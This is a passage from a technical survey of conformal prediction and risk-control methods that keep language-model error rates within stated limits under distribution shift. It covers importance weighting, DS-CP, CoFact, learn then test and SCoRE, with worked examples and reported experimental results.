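Suppose the classifier estimates the specialist share of deployment at 40% when it is really 50%. The estimated weights are then 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, and the subtracted term is ½ × (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1, so a 10% limit on errors becomes a 20% limit. The actual effect is usually much smaller, because errors in the weights matter only to the extent that they shift weight between questions with different error rates. If the system answers wrongly on 5% of routine questions and 20% of specialist ones, underestimating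 the specialist share by 10 percentage points changes the joint error rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

The operator can't compute this bound, because it contains the true weights. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), which deals with missing data, proposes a bound that can be estimated. This bound uses a second classifier to test how well the estimated weights reproduce the target. The guaranteed coverage falls only slightly if the classifier does little better than guessing, and falls further the more easily it separates the data. A weak classifier can miss a real difference, so a result close to guessing is reassuring only if the classifier is strong.

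Pournaderi shows that estimated weights can also give lower variance in large samples than the true ones, when the ratio is fitted with a simple parametric model on data that include the calibration prompts. Suppose that 25 of 100 calibration questions happen to be specialist, instead of the expected 20, and that half of the target questions are specialist. The true weights give the specialist calibration questions 57% of the total weight, which is too much. Weights computed from the actual counts give them exactly 50%. But reusing the calibration prompts breaks the separation that the bound above requires. For risk control, Lou and Luo describe the case of an estimated ratio as open.

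### Why prompts produce extreme weights

The more detail a classifier can use, the more easily it separates source prompts from target prompts, and the more extreme its odds become. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the odds from 99 to 999, so a small error in the classifier's confidence can change a weight tenfold.

Even a perfect classifier would produce extreme weights in high dimensions, because small shifts in many features multiply together. Suppose prompts have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of source prompts and 60% of target prompts. Each feature multiplies the weight by 1.2 if present and by 0.8 if absent, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per feature. After 100 features, the average squared weight is about 50, so 1,000 calibration questions have an effective sample size of only about 20.

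Many of those features may be unrelated to errors. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that the ratio must describe every change in the inputs, including changes that don't affect the outcome. These irrelevant changes make the weighted average noisier even when the operator knows the ratio exactly. For instance, if deployed users format their prompts differently, the classifier may separate source from target by formatting alone, even if formatting doesn't affect whether the model answers correctly.

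A common remedy is to compress the prompts first. An embedding model maps prompts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and the classifier works on those vectors. Jiao and colleagues show that weighting in a lower-dimensional space preserves the target risk as long as the representation keeps everything relevant to the outcome, but a learned representation may lose some of it. Suppose an embedding places questions about two countries' tax laws at the same point, and the model answers questions about one country much more accurately. If the other country's share of these questions is larger in deployment, the error rate at that point rises, even though no individual question has become harder. The weights can't correct for this because they depend only on the embedding.

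Sentence embeddings still have hundreds of dimensions, so extreme weights can remain even after this step.

### Clipping

The simplest way to limit the weights is to cap them. Aldirawi and colleagues note that capping makes the estimated risk less variable but generally biased. The questions whose weights are capped are the ones most typical of deployment, and they count for less than they should.

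*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) corrects for the bias. The expected loss of coverage is at most the average amount by which the cap lowers the weights plus the average error in estimating the capped weights. The first term can be estimated accurately from data, so the operator can raise the target coverage by that amount. The correction can be large. Capping the specialist weight at 2 instead of 2.5 lowers the average weight by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and correcting for this would use up an entire 10% error limit.

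Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of source and target. When the mixture has equal parts of each, this ratio never exceeds 2, even where the ordinary target-to-source ratio is infinite. They then cap the estimate at a level that depends on the sample size and convert it to an ordinary weight. Their convergence proofs cover regression, so the method gives an operator better weights but no conformal guarantee.

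### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights without first estimating a probability or a density. It weights the calibration questions so that the weighted average of each function in a large family of smooth functions matches its average on the target as closely as possible. The largest remaining difference between the two averages, across all functions in the family, is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Each weight must lie between 0 and a fixed cap, and the weights must average about 1.

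Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, connect this method to set coverage. For given prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels, the gap between actual and stated coverage is at most

C × MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size).

C and ε measure how well the smooth functions can describe the way scores depend on the prompt. The first term is large if the weighted calibration set still differs from the target, and the last is large if a few questions hold most of the weight. A higher cap tends to lower the first term and raise the last.

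The constants make this bound more useful for understanding the method than for certifying a system. With δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 20 percentage points at an effective sample size of 1,000, and it doesn't fall below 5 points until the effective sample size passes 15,000. Even with smaller constants, the method would lack an exact guarantee, because its quantile leaves out the new question's share of the weight. The guarantee holds only in the limit, with coverage approaching the stated level if the mismatch vanishes and the effective sample size keeps growing.

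When source and target barely overlap, no bounded weights can make the source match the target. A selective version of KMM-CP therefore selects the weights and the target points to keep together, dropping points that the calibration data can't represent. Its guarantee covers only the points it keeps. This suits an abstention system, which could abstain on the dropped prompts.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the methods on five datasets of molecules, predicting properties such as toxicity. Each test set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of its dataset. The table gives the gap between actual and stated coverage in percentage points, averaged over stated levels from 50% to 90%.

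| Dataset | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Matching, best-supported half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, classifier weights made the results worse. Kernel mean matching reduced the gap on all five datasets, though on BBB-Martins it left a gap of 32 points. The selective version did best on every dataset, but it made predictions for only half of the test molecules. The paper's main result is that this version reduces the average gap by 55% compared with an earlier density-based method. On the same figures, matching without selection reduces it by only about 19%, so most of the improvement comes from declining to predict. The test used 64-dimensional features from a network trained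 on molecules, so the gains may not carry over to prompts.

### DS-CP

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026; ICML) applies classifier weights to language models. Its method, DS-CP, produces prediction sets for a batch of deployment prompts at once.

1. Embed the calibration questions and the batch of unlabelled prompts.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the two groups, and convert its odds into a weight ŵᵢ for each calibration question.
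3. Let λ be the largest of these weights.
4. Compute the weighted quantile as in the exact rule, but give the score at infinity the weight λ instead of the new question's own weight.
5. Use the resulting cut-off for every prompt in the batch.

The third and fourth steps differ most from the exact rule. Under that rule, a prompt unlike anything in the calibration set gets an enormous weight, and the prediction set then contains every possible answer, which makes it valid but useless. In DS-CP, the weight at infinity depends only on the calibration questions, so one strange prompt can't expand the set this way.

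An abstention system could make the same substitution by using λ in place of w_new in the weighted risk rule. In the 100-question example, λ would be 2.5, and every question would get the threshold that the exact rule gives to specialist questions. The exact rule protects against unfamiliar questions by making the system abstain on the rare questions that have a weight of 20 and no calibration examples. With the substitution, the system would lose this protection and answer any of those questions whose risk score fell below the shared threshold.

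To justify it, Lin and colleagues extend a theorem from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by Barber, Candès and colleagues. The 2023 theorem covers any fixed weights between 0 and 1, whether or not they equal a density ratio, with a weight of 1 for the new point. It limits how much coverage is lost when the data aren't exchangeable. Lin and colleagues allow weights computed from the prompts, provided that λ is at least as large as every calibration weight. Their bound is

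set coverage ≥ 1 − α − E[π₁d₁ + … + πₙdₙ],

where πᵢ is calibration question i's share of the total weight, including λ. To define dᵢ, take the list of all n + 1 scores and swap question i's score with the new question's. The total variation distance between the original list and the swapped one, given the weights, is dᵢ. Exchangeable data with equal weights have dᵢ = 0 for every i, and the standard guarantee returns.

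Suppose further that each score depends only on its own prompt's embedding, and that the distribution of scores changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. The loss is then at most 2L times the average distance between the new prompt and the calibration questions, weighted by their shares. DS-CP can therefore tolerate a large change in the prompts if the calibration questions with most of the weight resemble the new prompts and similar questions have similar scores.

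DS-CP's bound holds for finite samples and remains valid when the estimated weights are wrong, but the operator can't calculate it without labels from the target. It stays above zero even when the weights are exactly right, because a routine calibration question's score has a different distribution from that of a question drawn from the deployment mix, so swapping them changes the list. The exact theorem, which requires perfect weights, has no loss in that case.

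Lin and colleagues also show how the method becomes more cautious as the effective sample size of the estimated weights, n_eff, falls. The share of the weight at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). In the 100-question example, n_eff is 64, so the bounds are 1.5% and 11.1%, and the actual share is 2.4%. When the share exceeds α, the prediction set contains every answer. With α = 0.1, this always happens if n_eff is below 9 and can't happen if it is above 81.

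The experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, divided into 17 subjects. Lin and colleagues calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models, 384-dimensional embeddings and α = 0.10. These shifts are severe because a question from one subject may have almost no chance of appearing in another, so the exact theorem's overlap condition may fail.

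Standard conformal prediction fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs for every model, and for several models even the median pair fell short. DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models and made shortfalls fewer and smaller. Its corrections were largest where the standard method had fallen furthest short, and small where that method already reached 90%. Some pairs still fell below 90% with DS-CP, and the prediction sets grew modestly.

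In one follow-up test, setting λ below the largest calibration weight could make coverage fall short on strongly shifted pairs, and setting it higher made the sets grow quickly with little gain in coverage. In another, swapping in two other embedding models and two other classifiers had little effect.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that DS-CP depends on the quality of the embeddings and the estimated ratio, and on having enough unlabelled prompts from the target distribution. It therefore doesn't suit a system that must respond to the first prompt from a new group of users. They also warn readers not to take larger prediction sets as evidence that the model is reliable. Open-ended answers would need new scores and tests. The main comparison was with standard conformal prediction, so the paper doesn't establish how much DS-CP improves on other weighting methods.

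The models are also old, although the paper doesn't list this as a limitation. They include Llama-2, Falcon and MPT-7B, and the paper reuses their outputs from a 2024 benchmark. Newer models make fewer errors on MMLU, and their confidence may vary less or differently from subject to subject. The method may well improve results for them too, but the size of the improvement has to be measured again on those models.

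### CoFact

DS-CP needs a batch of prompts from one target. In many deployments the prompts arrive one at a time and the mix keeps changing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, presented at the conference ICLR, update the estimated ratio after each prompt. Their method doesn't need to learn whether earlier answers were right, unlike most online conformal methods. (*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) combines similarity weights with online updates.)

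CoFact models the logarithm of the ratio as a linear function of the prompt's features. It runs several copies of this model with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest useful length. The short-lived copies adapt quickly to sudden changes, and the long-lived ones give steadier estimates when little is changing. CoFact averages the copies according to how well each has recently separated calibration prompts from deployed ones. It then uses the result to compute the exact weighted quantile, including the new prompt's own estimated weight.

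CoFact applies the threshold to each claim in a response rather than to the whole question. It splits the response into claims, scores each one for factuality and deletes those that score below the threshold. A response counts as an error if at least one false claim remains. If a short answer makes only one claim, deleting it would amount to abstaining, but the experiments measured the share of claims kept rather than the share of questions answered.

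The guarantee concerns the average error rate over T prompts. With high probability, its distance from α is at most of the order of

max(T^(−2/3) V^(2/3), T^(−1/2)) + n^(−1/2),

where n is the number of calibration examples and V adds up how much the distribution changes from one prompt to the next. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out, so the formula describes a rate of improvement and doesn't give a margin for a particular system. If V stays fixed, the first term shrinks like 1/√T. If the distribution changes by a constant amount at every step, V grows in proportion to T and the first term doesn't shrink at all.

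Hu and colleagues need four assumptions for this. First, the chance that a claim is true must stay the same for a given prompt and response, and the true ratio must be bounded. Second, the ratio must belong to the log-linear family that CoFact fits. The other two are technical conditions on the fitting loss and on the estimated weights, which must not collapse towards zero. The second assumption is demanding for text because the chosen features must capture the shift completely. Even if all four hold, CoFact no longer has an exact guarantee for each new prompt. The error rate could exceed α for a long stretch and fall below it in another.

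The first experiments used MedLFQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, and WikiData, a set of short biographies. Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 steps: a gradual transition, a smooth cycle, a square wave and random switching. They aimed for 90% of responses to contain no false claims, and compared CoFact with the standard conformal threshold and with a conditional method with guarantees for groups of questions. The table gives the range of results across the four patterns, with each result averaged over five runs.

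| Method | MedLFQA: no false claims | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: no false claims | WikiData: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8–82.8% | 91.0–91.2% | 87.5–88.4% | 78.0–78.2% |
| Conditional | 93.7–94.9% | 36.4–40.0% | 71.6–72.6% | 90.9–91.0% |
| CoFact | 89.4–90.0% | 71.4–71.8% | 89.5–89.7% | 74.8–74.9% |

CoFact came within a percentage point of the target in every case, but it kept fewer claims than the standard threshold did. The loss was larger where the standard threshold had missed the target by more. On WikiData, CoFact improved on the standard threshold by one or two points and kept about three percentage points fewer claims. On MedLFQA, it improved by seven to nine points and kept about twenty percentage points fewer.

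Simulated shifts favor a method that assumes a smooth, simple ratio, so the test on real prompts is more informative. WildChat+ pairs real users' prompts with generated responses and factuality labels. Hu and colleagues calibrated on the earlier half of the data and tested on the later half, in which the mix of topics kept changing. CoFact missed the 90% target during the first 50 steps, when it had seen few new prompts, and came close to it after about step 150. The standard threshold stayed below the target. Operators who rely on CoFact are therefore least protected just after a change, when the standard threshold is also most likely to be wrong.

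### Group shares for a continually trained model

If a shift changes only the sizes of known groups, the operator just has to estimate each group's share of the deployed questions. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) estimates these shares for a model that its developers fine-tune on one domain after another. The developers keep some labelled questions from each domain, but deployed questions arrive without domain labels.

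The method assigns each deployed question to the domain whose average embedding is closest. Some assignments are wrong, so it uses the calibration questions, whose domains are known, to measure how often each kind of mistake occurs. Suppose there are two domains, routine and specialist, and the method labels 80% of specialist questions and 10% of routine ones as specialist. If it labels 45% of deployed questions as specialist, the true share s of specialist questions satisfies 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.45, which gives s = 50%. With more domains, the calculation becomes a system of linear equations.

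The operator can then reweight the calibration questions to match the estimated shares or draw a new calibration sample with those shares. Zhou and Cheng expect reweighting to be more stable for small domains, which may have few questions in a random sample.

The method also includes a rejection rule based on the entropy of the model's sampled answers. The system refuses to answer when the entropy is high, adds "can't answer" to the prediction set in doubtful cases, and otherwise returns an ordinary set. A grid search divides the permitted error between answerable and unanswerable questions to make the sets as small as possible on the calibration data.

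Zhou and Cheng tested the method on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with error limits from 5% to 25%. In the main test they divided TriviaQA into five domains by keyword and used 1,000 calibration questions from each. One domain supplied 3,000 test questions and each of the others supplied 200 to 500. The unweighted threshold gave more coverage than required when the easier geography questions dominated, and too little when the harder entertainment questions did. Reweighting and resampling both brought coverage close to the target.

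The estimated domain sizes were accurate. When entertainment was the dominant domain, the average relative error was 1% for entertainment and 4 to 10% for the smaller domains. These errors give a total variation distance of under 2%, so by the bound given earlier they could lower coverage by at most about two percentage points. On HotpotQA, where the domains overlap more, relative errors reached 24% for the smaller domains.

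The prediction sets were often too large to be useful as answers. For Llama-3.1-8B with entertainment dominant, measuring uncertainty by entropy gave sets that contained 10.5 answers on average at a 5% error limit and 3.7 at a 10% limit. Training a small classifier to predict whether the model could answer gave larger sets, with averages of 11.1 and 4.5.

The proof of coverage assumes the estimated shares are correct. Even if they were, the exact guarantee wouldn't hold, because the weighted quantile leaves out the new question's weight and the grid search reuses the calibration data. With 5,000 calibration questions, the missing weight should matter little. The larger assumption is that the distribution of questions within each domain stays the same, which group-weighted conformal prediction with known shares also assumes.

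After each round of fine-tuning, Zhou and Cheng can reuse the labelled questions but have to sample new answers and recompute the thresholds, because fine-tuning can change which questions the model gets wrong. They list this repeated computation as a limitation.

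## Controlling the error rate among answered questions

Users care about what fraction of the answers they receive are wrong, and a limit on the joint error rate does not control that fraction.

Bai and Jin (2026) explain in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* when each limit is useful. A joint limit suits an operator with a fixed budget for errors, however many questions the system answers. A selective limit suits systems that should release only reliable outputs, such as AI-written radiology reports that go to clinicians.

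Under a shift, the two rates can differ widely. In the 100-question example, the weighted rule gave τ = 0.3 for a joint limit of 10%. Suppose the system answers 40 routine and 4 specialist questions at that threshold.

| | Routine | Specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Answered wrongly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight of answered questions | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Weight of wrong answers | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 |

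Without weights, the selective error rate is 4/44 = 9.1%. With weights it is 6.25/35 = 17.9%, because specialist questions make up 29% of the answers in deployment and the system gets half of them wrong. The weighted joint error rate is 6.25%, since the system abstains on 65% of the deployed questions. An operator who checked only the unweighted selective rate and the weighted joint rate would find both below 10% and miss the 17.9% error rate among answers in deployment.

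### Why the standard rule does not carry over

The selective error rate is a ratio that can rise or fall as τ increases, so the proof for the joint error rate does not apply. Also, an operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the largest one that looks safe may pick one that looks safe only by luck.

A simple rearrangement removes the ratio. Let A be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let L be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the system ever answers at a fixed τ, its selective error rate in deployment is at most α exactly when

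E[w · A · (L − α)] ≤ 0,

where the average is over the source. With α = 0.10, a right answer adds −0.1 times its weight to the total and a wrong answer adds 0.9 times its weight. In the example, the unweighted total is 4 − 4.4 = −0.4, which passes. The weighted total is 6.25 − 3.5 = 2.75, which fails.

This linear form is still not monotone in τ. An earlier method took the largest τ at which the unweighted total is at most −1, and Wang and colleagues constructed an exact counterexample in which the method exceeds its error limit. This can happen, for example, when the risk score is useless and the model gets 15% of questions wrong at every score. Every threshold then has a selective error rate of 15%, so the system can meet a 10% limit only by never answering. But the method accepts a threshold whenever the model correctly answers the ten calibration questions with the lowest risk scores.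 This happens with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and higher thresholds give the method more chances to accept one that breaks the limit. In the same situation, the system can meet a joint limit of 10% while answering about two thirds of the questions.

A small excess in the linear form also becomes larger in the selective error rate, because it is divided by the answer rate. At an answer rate of 35%, an excess of one percentage point becomes 2.9 points. The 14-point term in the bound by Aldirawi and colleagues, for 1,000 calibration questions and weights of up to 2.5, would become 40 points.

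Their bound also requires a threshold that is safe by some margin. A threshold at which the system never answers no longer qualifies, because its total in the linear form is exactly zero, which leaves no margin. The operator therefore needs a threshold at which the system answers some questions and its selective error rate is known to be below α.

### Learn then test

Learn then test, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos and collaborators introduced in 2021, doesn't need a monotone loss. Without distribution shift, it controls the selective error rate as follows.

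1. Fix a list of K thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration questions that the system answers and the wrong answers among them.
3. Find the highest true error rate at which so few wrong answers would still have a probability of at least δ/K. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.
4. Use the largest τ whose bound is at most α. If there is none, abstain on everything.

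The selective error rate at the chosen τ is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. Dong and Shinnou (2026) give a short proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. At a fixed τ, each calibration question is independently unanswered, answered correctly or answered wrongly. The number of wrong answers, given the number of answered questions, therefore follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true selective error rate. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so all K hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the operator can choose any of the corresponding thresholds.

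Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides δ by K, but their printed algorithm scans the observed scores and uses the undivided δ at each one. Code that follows the algorithm would not have the theorem's guarantee.

Exact bounds require a fair number of answers to be tight. With 4 errors in 44 answers and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate is 19.6%, even for a single threshold chosen in advance. To certify a 10% limit at one threshold, the operator needs at least 29 answers, all of them correct. With a grid of 100 thresholds, the minimum is 73.

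### Bounds for unequal weights

The binomial calculation uses only the number of errors, but under a shift the weighted selective error rate also depends on which questions the errors fall on. In the example, this rate would be 7.1% if all four errors were on routine questions and 28.6% if all four were on specialist questions.

Rejection sampling, which discards calibration questions until the rest resemble the target, would restore equal weights. But it would keep only the 4 answered specialist questions and about 10 of the 40 answered routine ones. Fourteen answers are too few to certify a 10% limit on the error rate, even if all of them are correct.

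Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, instead keep all the data and weight the calibration losses inside learn then test. They tried this on two tasks:

- In a synthetic fraud-detection task, they limited the false positive rate and tried to miss as little fraud as possible.
- In image classification, they limited how often a prediction set missed the correct label and tried to keep the sets small.

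The method was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling, with fewer missed frauds and smaller sets overall. Neither task included a measure of errors among answered questions. But the linear form is an average of weighted losses, so the same approach could in principle control the selective error rate.

Such a test needs an upper bound on the average of Z = w · A · (L − α). Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of Z, which is 2.5 in the example. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance V, and its margin is

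√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where R is the range. With 100 questions and δ = 0.05, both methods give a margin of about 31 percentage points, which is useless. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, the Hoeffding margin is 3.1 points and the Bernstein margin is 1.1. Divided by the answer rate of 35%, these become 8.7 and 3.2 points of selective error. The specialist errors contribute about 90% of the variance, so the Bernstein margin would be smaller if the system made fewer of them.

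Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use this kind of bound without weights. Z is zero when the system abstains, so its variance falls with the answer rate p. As p falls, the main part of the margin on the selective error rate then grows like 1/√p, whereas the margin from Hoeffding's bound grows like 1/p. At an answer rate of 4%, these factors are 5 and 25. On one image task, this let the system accept 22 percentage points more of the inputs than a Hoeffding-based method, but on another the Hoeffding-based method did better. Yu and Liu claim no guarantee under distribution shift. Their certificate also enforces a minimum answer rate, a requirement that *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies under covariate shift.

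Two other papers use weights to give high-probability bounds, though not specifically on the selective error rate. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a bound under covariate shift that depends on the sum of the squared weights, which also appears in the formula for effective sample size. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) mainly addresses shifts that a system causes through its own earlier decisions, but its reweighting also works for ordinary covariate shift if the operator can quantify the shift.

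### Limits on average and limits with stated confidence

Methods that limit error only on average over calibration sets, such as conformal risk control, usually let the system answer more questions than learn then test does. In simulations without a shift, Bai and Jin's average-based method answered far more questions than methods that add a Hoeffding or Rademacher margin valid for all thresholds at once. But the methods with a margin also give a stronger guarantee, and the simulated losses were continuous. For yes-or-no errors, exact binomial bounds would narrow the gap.

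There are two ways to define the average. Wang and colleagues limit the expected number of wrong answers divided by the expected number of answers. Bai and Jin limit the expected share of wrong answers in a batch of prompts, and count this share as zero if the system answers none of them. When each answer is scored as either right or wrong, this expected share is called the false discovery rate. Suppose a system answers nothing in 80% of batches, and answers ten questions in each of the others and gets five wrong. Its false discovery rate is 10%, even though half of the answers users see are wrong.

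The two definitions nearly agree when the calibration set and the batch are both large, because the answer rate then varies little. With a batch of one, the false discovery rate equals the joint error rate. For a system that must decide on each prompt as it arrives, limiting the false discovery rate therefore gives no more protection than limiting the joint error rate.

Even if the selective error rate stays within α with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, its average can exceed α, since the system might perform very badly on the remaining sets. Wang and colleagues show that the average can then be as high as α + (1 − α)δ/r, where r is the overall answer rate. With α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and r = 0.35, this is about 23%. This worst case assumes that every answer is wrong whenever the limit of α is exceeded.

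### Weighted conformal p-values

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, showed how to achieve exact control of the false discovery rate when the weights are known. Their main application is choosing drug candidates for further testing, where a false discovery is a molecule that does not work. In question answering, it is a wrong answer that the system releases.

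Each deployed prompt gets a p-value:

p = (weight of wrongly answered calibration questions with a lower risk score + w_new) / (total calibration weight + w_new).

Apart from ties, p equals the left-hand side of the weighted risk rule when τ is set to the prompt's own risk score. Answering whenever p ≤ α therefore limits the joint error rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to limit the false discovery rate in a batch of m prompts. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are at most αk/m, and the system answers those k prompts. The p-value estimates the joint error rate and k/m is the answer rate, so the procedure keeps their ratio at or below α.

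In the example, a prompt with a risk score of 0.3 has a p-value of 6.8% if it is routine and 8.5% if it is specialist. If the system answers 35% of the batch, a 10% limit on the error rate among answered questions requires p-values of at most 3.5%, so neither prompt passes. Even with no calibration errors below its score, a specialist prompt has a p-value of 2.5/102.5 = 2.4%, so it can pass only if the system answers about a quarter of the batch or more.

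The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires a form of positive dependence, in which a low p-value for one prompt makes low p-values for the others more likely. Unweighted conformal p-values have this property because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be high, every p-value falls. Jin and Candès constructed a case in which weighted p-values lack this property. A weighted p-value can also be low because the calibration questions happen to have small weights, and this may coincide with higher p-values for other prompts.

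Their replacement, weighted conformalized selection, handles each prompt j separately:

1. Recompute the p-values of the other prompts as if prompt j were a calibration question that the model got wrong.
2. Set prompt j's own p-value to zero, run Benjamini–Hochberg, and let k be the number of prompts selected.
3. Provisionally accept prompt j if its original p-value is at most αk/m.

Because k can differ between prompts, a final step removes some of the provisional answers, either at random or by a fixed rule. The false discovery rate is then at most α for calibration sets and batches of any size.

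The extra steps may matter little in practice. Jin and Candès tested the methods on 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, under a distribution shift with known weights. Over 200 runs, their procedure and plain Benjamini–Hochberg both kept the false discovery rate within limits of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation. They also proved that plain Benjamini–Hochberg meets its limit as the calibration set grows, provided the weights are bounded. They consider it a reasonable option.

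Errors in the weights are more serious. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the false discovery rate is at most about γ²α for a large batch. If the operator estimates the specialist share of deployment at 40% instead of 50%, γ is 1.25 and a 10% limit becomes 15.6%. Because γ depends on the worst estimate for any prompt, one badly estimated region can make this bound useless, even if its prompts are rare.

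Covariate shift does not change the order in which the system should answer prompts. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) shows that the likelihood ratio for ranking candidates is the same with and without the shift. For question answering, the system should therefore rank prompts by the odds that the model's answer is wrong and use the weights only to decide where to stop answering.

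### SCoRE

Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, replaces p-values with e-values. It also handles losses between 0 and 1, such as a scaled count of the mistakes in a report. An e-value E for a prompt is a non-negative number that satisfies 𝔼[L · E] ≤ 1, where L is the unknown loss. A large e-value is evidence that answering is safe.

This property gives a joint limit. If the system answers only when E ≥ 1/α, the loss on any answered prompt is at most αLE, so the expected loss is at most α. For a selective limit, the system finds the largest k for which at least k of the m e-values are at least m/(αk), and answers the prompts with those e-values. Each answered prompt adds L/k, which is at most αLE/m, to the error share. Summing over the batch gives an expected share of at most α. This holds however the e-values depend on one another, so the problem with weighted p-values doesn't arise.

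Under covariate shift with yes-or-no errors, SCoRE computes the e-value of prompt j as follows.

1. For each threshold τ, add up the weights of the wrongly answered calibration questions with scores at or below τ. If prompt j's score is also at or below τ, add its weight as if its answer were wrong. Divide by the total weight including prompt j's.
2. Divide the result by the share of the batch with scores at or below τ, counting prompt j as one of them. This estimates the selective error rate.
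3. Take the largest τ at which the estimate is at most α.
4. If prompt j's score is above this τ, its e-value is zero. Otherwise its e-value is 1 divided by the figure from the first step.

The numerator comes from the calibration set, and the unweighted denominator comes from the unlabelled batch. Weighted exchangeability implies E[L · E] ≤ 1.

Suppose the only possible thresholds are 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.2 the system answers 36 routine and 2 specialist calibration questions, all correctly. In a batch of 1,000 prompts, 275 score below 0.2 and 350 below 0.3. With α = 0.10, the threshold 0.3 fails for both kinds of prompt. At 0.2, the estimate for a specialist prompt is (2.5/102.5)/0.275 = 8.9%, which passes. The e-value is 41 for specialist prompts and 161 for routine ones. Both exceed 1,000/(0.1 × 275) = 36.4, the minimum needed to answer all 275 prompts, so the system answers them all.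 Under the joint limit, it could have used a threshold of 0.3 and answered 350.

The basic selective version tends to be too cautious. Bai and Jin divide the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1, which preserves the guarantee and lets the system answer more prompts. However, the system could answer a different set of prompts if it is run again on the same data.

If the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the estimates approach the true weights. Bai and Jin also describe a version whose weights satisfy an additional balancing condition. Its guarantee holds for large samples if either the weights or a model of the expected loss is accurate.

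In tests on four drug datasets under a shift, SCoRE used weights from a classifier and kept the cost of failed candidates within its limits across 100 runs. The shift was mild, however, because it depended on molecular weight through a function that varies by less than a factor of two. In simulations with three other shifts, including one whose weights varied about sixfold, the error rates stayed close to their limits.

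The language-model test used AI-written chest X-ray reports, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing in each run. SCoRE met its limits there too, but Bai and Jin didn't introduce a shift, so their experiments don't show how well SCoRE works for a language model whose prompts have changed.

### Language-model methods that assume no shift

Several methods designed for language models limit the selective error rate only when calibration and deployment match.

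*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound from learn then test but does not divide δ by the number of thresholds. It raises τ step by step and requires every threshold up to the chosen one to pass. This is valid if the operator fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure. The lowest thresholds have too few answers to pass, so the operator has to start at one with enough.

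On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN retained 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at an error limit of 15%, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method based on p-values and Benjamini–Hochberg. However, the model's error rate without abstention was about 16.5%, so the limit required only a small improvement. The comparison also counted a trial as retaining nothing if its test error exceeded the limit. This penalises conformal alignment, which limits only the average error and can be expected to exceed the limit in some trials.

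Under a shift, COIN would need a weighted bound instead of the binomial one. Rejection sampling would let it keep the binomial bound but would leave fewer answers. With less calibration data, COIN became more cautious but stayed within the error limit. On TriviaQA with a 15% limit, its test error was 10.2% when a tenth of the questions were available for calibration and 12.6% when half were.

Geometry-calibrated abstention, a method from Xu and colleagues, fixes the answer rate and then derives a lower bound on the chance that a released answer is right. By Bayes' rule, this chance equals the model's overall accuracy times the share of its right answers that the system releases, divided by the answer rate. The risk score combines the model's confidence with measures of how strongly its layers change the text's representation as it produces an answer, so the method requires access to the model's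 activations.

On six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the released answers were correct, the highest among the scores compared. A selective error rate of 25% is still high for many uses, but the main results came from a model of only 4 billion parameters. The bound treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 4.6 percentage points, so the bound would need a further margin to be a guarantee.

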